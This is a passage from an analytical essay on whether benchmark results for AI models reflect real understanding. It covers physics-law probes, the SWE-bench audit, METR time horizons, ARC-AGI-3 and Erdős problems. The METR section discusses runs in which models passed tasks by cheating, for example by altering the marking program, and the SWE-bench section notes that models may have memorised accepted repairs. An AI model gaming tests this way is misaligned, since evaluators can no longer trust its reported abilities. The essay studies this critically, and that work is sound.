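Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the nine models, answering 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly for the real articles and 92.3 per cent for the invented ones. This 3.4-point drop means it made nearly 1.8 times as many mistakes on the invented articles. Scores fell further on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the names and numbers, where all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. When the right answer stayed the same in the invented version, only three of the nine clearly did worse.

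Few of the errors seem to come from models giving the real answer from memory, since for each model only 1 to 3 per cent of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real one. Familiar names seem to help in some less direct way, which Tighidet and colleagues don't claim to have identified. When they varied how many of the names and numbers were replaced, accuracy was lowest at about half and partly recovered when all were replaced. A half-altered article about Apollo may be harder for a model because the mission is still identifiable but the details contradict what the model has learned about it. Letting one of the models reason for longer didn't remove the gap between real and invented articles.

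The name of a space programme has no bearing on how many years it lasted, so if a model can work this out for Apollo but not for an invented programme, its ability is narrower than its score on Apollo suggests. But Sonnet 4.6 still got more than nine in ten questions right on the invented articles, far more than we would expect if it were reciting. People may also make more mistakes when every name in a passage is unfamiliar, and only a test on people could show how much of the drop is peculiar to language models.

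### Predicting orbits and knowing the force

A harder test is to ask for something different from what the model was trained to predict. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet.

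Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a small model on the orbits in ten million simulated solar systems. The model had the same general design as a language model but read a series of positions instead of words. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). Someone who tested only these predictions might have concluded that the model had discovered gravity.

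Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to predict forces, reasoning that how a learner fills the gaps in a small set of examples reveals what it already knew. They gave the model the true force at 1 per cent of the positions in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and had a computer search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method with direct access to the planets' masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information.

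Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello, in which different orders of moves can lead to the same board. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained models to predict the labels from a few examples. Although the models almost always chose legal moves, they didn't reliably give the same label to two games that had reached the same board. When the researchers trained one model to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but left the same moves legal as on the real board. The model had kept roughly the information it needed to choose legal moves, as it was originally trained to do.

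In a smaller experiment, they tried three language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the centre, and the strength of the force at ten of them. It had to fill in the other 440. Nobody told it that the numbers were forces. In the example that Vafa and colleagues print, one known value is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, at the position (−26.06, −7.01). The square of the distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), it is about 657. The masses haven't changed, so by Newton's law the force there is

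2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728/657 ≈ 3.22 × 10⁻⁵.

One known value is therefore enough to find all the others. The models had ten, and most of their answers were still poor.

These models had been trained on many explanations of Newton's law and could presumably have stated it. As in the Potemkin study, being able to state a rule didn't guarantee being able to use it. On Strevens's account, the models would count as grasping the law poorly, because they didn't recognize an instance of it. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it tested. It would also have been useful to repeat the experiment after telling the models that the numbers were forces. If they had then done well, their difficulty would have been recognizing where the law applies rather than working out what follows from it.

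### What the orbit model was missing

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the orbit model was set up. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each treated as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals had no more in common than any other two. The model had to learn which intervals were close together, and Liu and colleagues found that it learned this only roughly. It could therefore hardly have learned a law that depends on distance.

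They trained new models that took in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions a model could see. Newton's method needs only two. If nothing pulled on a planet, its next step would be the same as its last one, and the force bends that step slightly. In symbols,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where *a* is the acceleration due to the force and Δ*t* is the time between positions. When a model could see only two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the force from its internal numbers almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999). When it could see 100 positions, they could read the force less well (about 0.9), but they could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly. The first model worked more like Newton and the second more like Kepler.

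The second model also predicted orbits better. The researchers had added small errors to the positions during training, and an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to such errors than a step calculated from two points. Choosing the model with the better score would therefore have meant choosing the one that encoded less of Newton's law.

Whether it understands less depends on the questions asked. Suppose a comet hits the planet and knocks it onto a new orbit. Newton's method should need only two positions after the collision to predict the new orbit, but an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would still mostly reflect the old one. Grimm and Ylikoski would ask this sort of what-if question, but a test made up of undisturbed orbits doesn't include any. A better score on that test is evidence of an ability to predict undisturbed orbits, and an examiner who cares only about those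 should prefer the second model.

Liu and colleagues show that this kind of model can represent the force, but not that Vafa and colleagues were wrong about the model they tested. Finding the force among a model's internal numbers doesn't prove that the model uses it, and the researchers had to know about the force before they could look for it.

### Tests that marked correct work wrong

Faulty marking may be part of the trouble with tests drawn from real work, unlike the studies of orbits and base-9 sums, where the right answers were not in doubt. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model has to repair a fault in real software. Test programs then check whether the repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The audit found that leading models had seen some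 of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and judged that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. In September the research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

The 59.4 per cent comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. If the faulty tests rejected every repair written without seeing the accepted one, a perfect programmer would score only about 84 per cent. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem never mentions. A good programmer would probably choose another name and fail, while a model that has seen the accepted repair could copy the name and pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mean that a model remembers more of the accepted repairs. The other 362 problems may well have fewer faults, because OpenAI had picked out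 the ones that models found difficult.

The audit gives reasons to think that some of the models' passes and some of their failures were undeserved. It doesn't show that the models are bad at programming, and finding out how well they program now will require another test.

### What counts as a pass

Even when a test problem is sound, the examiner must decide which ways of solving it are allowed. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

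An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different results. A model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves 45 honestly, passes 39 by cheating, and fails 16. Its odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles.

| Treatment of the 39 runs | Pass rate at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45 per cent | About 11 hours |
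| Leave them out | 74 per cent | About 94 hours |
| Count them as passes | 84 per cent | About 272 hours |

The pass rate less than doubles, but the time horizon becomes 24 times as long. The odds of success fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a modest rise in the pass rate greatly increases the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR has said that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it didn't regard its June figures as robust.

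An ability theorist can rule out the third treatment, counting a cheating run as a success, at least if the ability in question is to do the task. A model that finds and alters the marking program has shown some skill, but it hasn't repaired the software. Choosing between the other two treatments is harder. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may have been able to. Leaving the run out seems fairer, but if a model cheats mostly on tasks that are too difficult for it, this removes its worst results and overstates its ability. The best solution is to close the loophole and set the task again. Until then, the cheating runs provide very little evidence about whether the model can do those tasks, though the honest runs still count.

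### Unfamiliar games

In Chollet's view, developers can produce skill at a known task by giving a system enough practice, so the ARC puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small interactive environments, rather like video games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the environments. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, released this version in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

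This is some of the best evidence that optimized models can gain a broad ability. Because the private environments differ from the public ones, a model can't get far by storing solutions. Developers knew after March what kind of game to expect and could have invented thousands of similar ones for practice, so part of the improvement may be skill at this kind of game. But practice that helps with games one has never seen is much closer to learning than to memorizing, and Hills would not discount the skill because it came from practice. The score doesn't measure understanding of physics or ethics, however, since the test has no questions about either.

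Within six months, the rise also showed that the March score of below 1 per cent did not mean models of this kind would never manage such tasks.

ARC Prize reported a second score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that shows the model what is happening in the game and carries out its moves. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a long game requires selecting which earlier events to keep in its input. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike and which ARC Prize uses to compare them. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in its model's input.

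As with the sociologist and her computer, the two scores belong to different test-takers, GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness and GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's. Barman and colleagues accept that some agents may need an interface made for them, much as a candidate with poor eyesight may need large print. If OpenAI's features only help the model keep track of what it has seen, the standard harness was hiding part of its ability. If they contained knowledge about how to play the games, some of the credit would belong to OpenAI's engineers. ARC Prize said that it wasn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

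### Problems without known answers

The surest way to keep answers out of a model's training data is to ask questions that nobody has answered. Barman and colleagues recommend lists of such questions, and compare the questions to mathematical conjectures that people expect to be settled soon.

Epoch AI compiled a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in the official run. Solving even two is impressive because no published solution was known that the model could have memorized, and a mathematician can check a proof step by step without trusting whoever wrote it. Someone still has to check that each problem really was open, because an old or obscure paper may contain a forgotten solution.

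The 66 failures are much less informative. Many mathematicians who understand the surrounding theory very well haven't solved these problems either, so failing to solve one is almost no evidence of a lack of understanding, though solving one can be strong evidence of an ability. Nearly everyone gets easy questions right, so on those only a mistake is very informative.

A proof also leaves some of the abilities on Hills's list untested. A model might find a proof by trying an enormous number of routes until one worked. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't show whether the model could explain why the result holds or adapt the argument to a similar problem. An examiner could follow up by removing one of the assumptions and asking which step of the proof would fail. Because the proof is new, the model could not have memorized that answer either.
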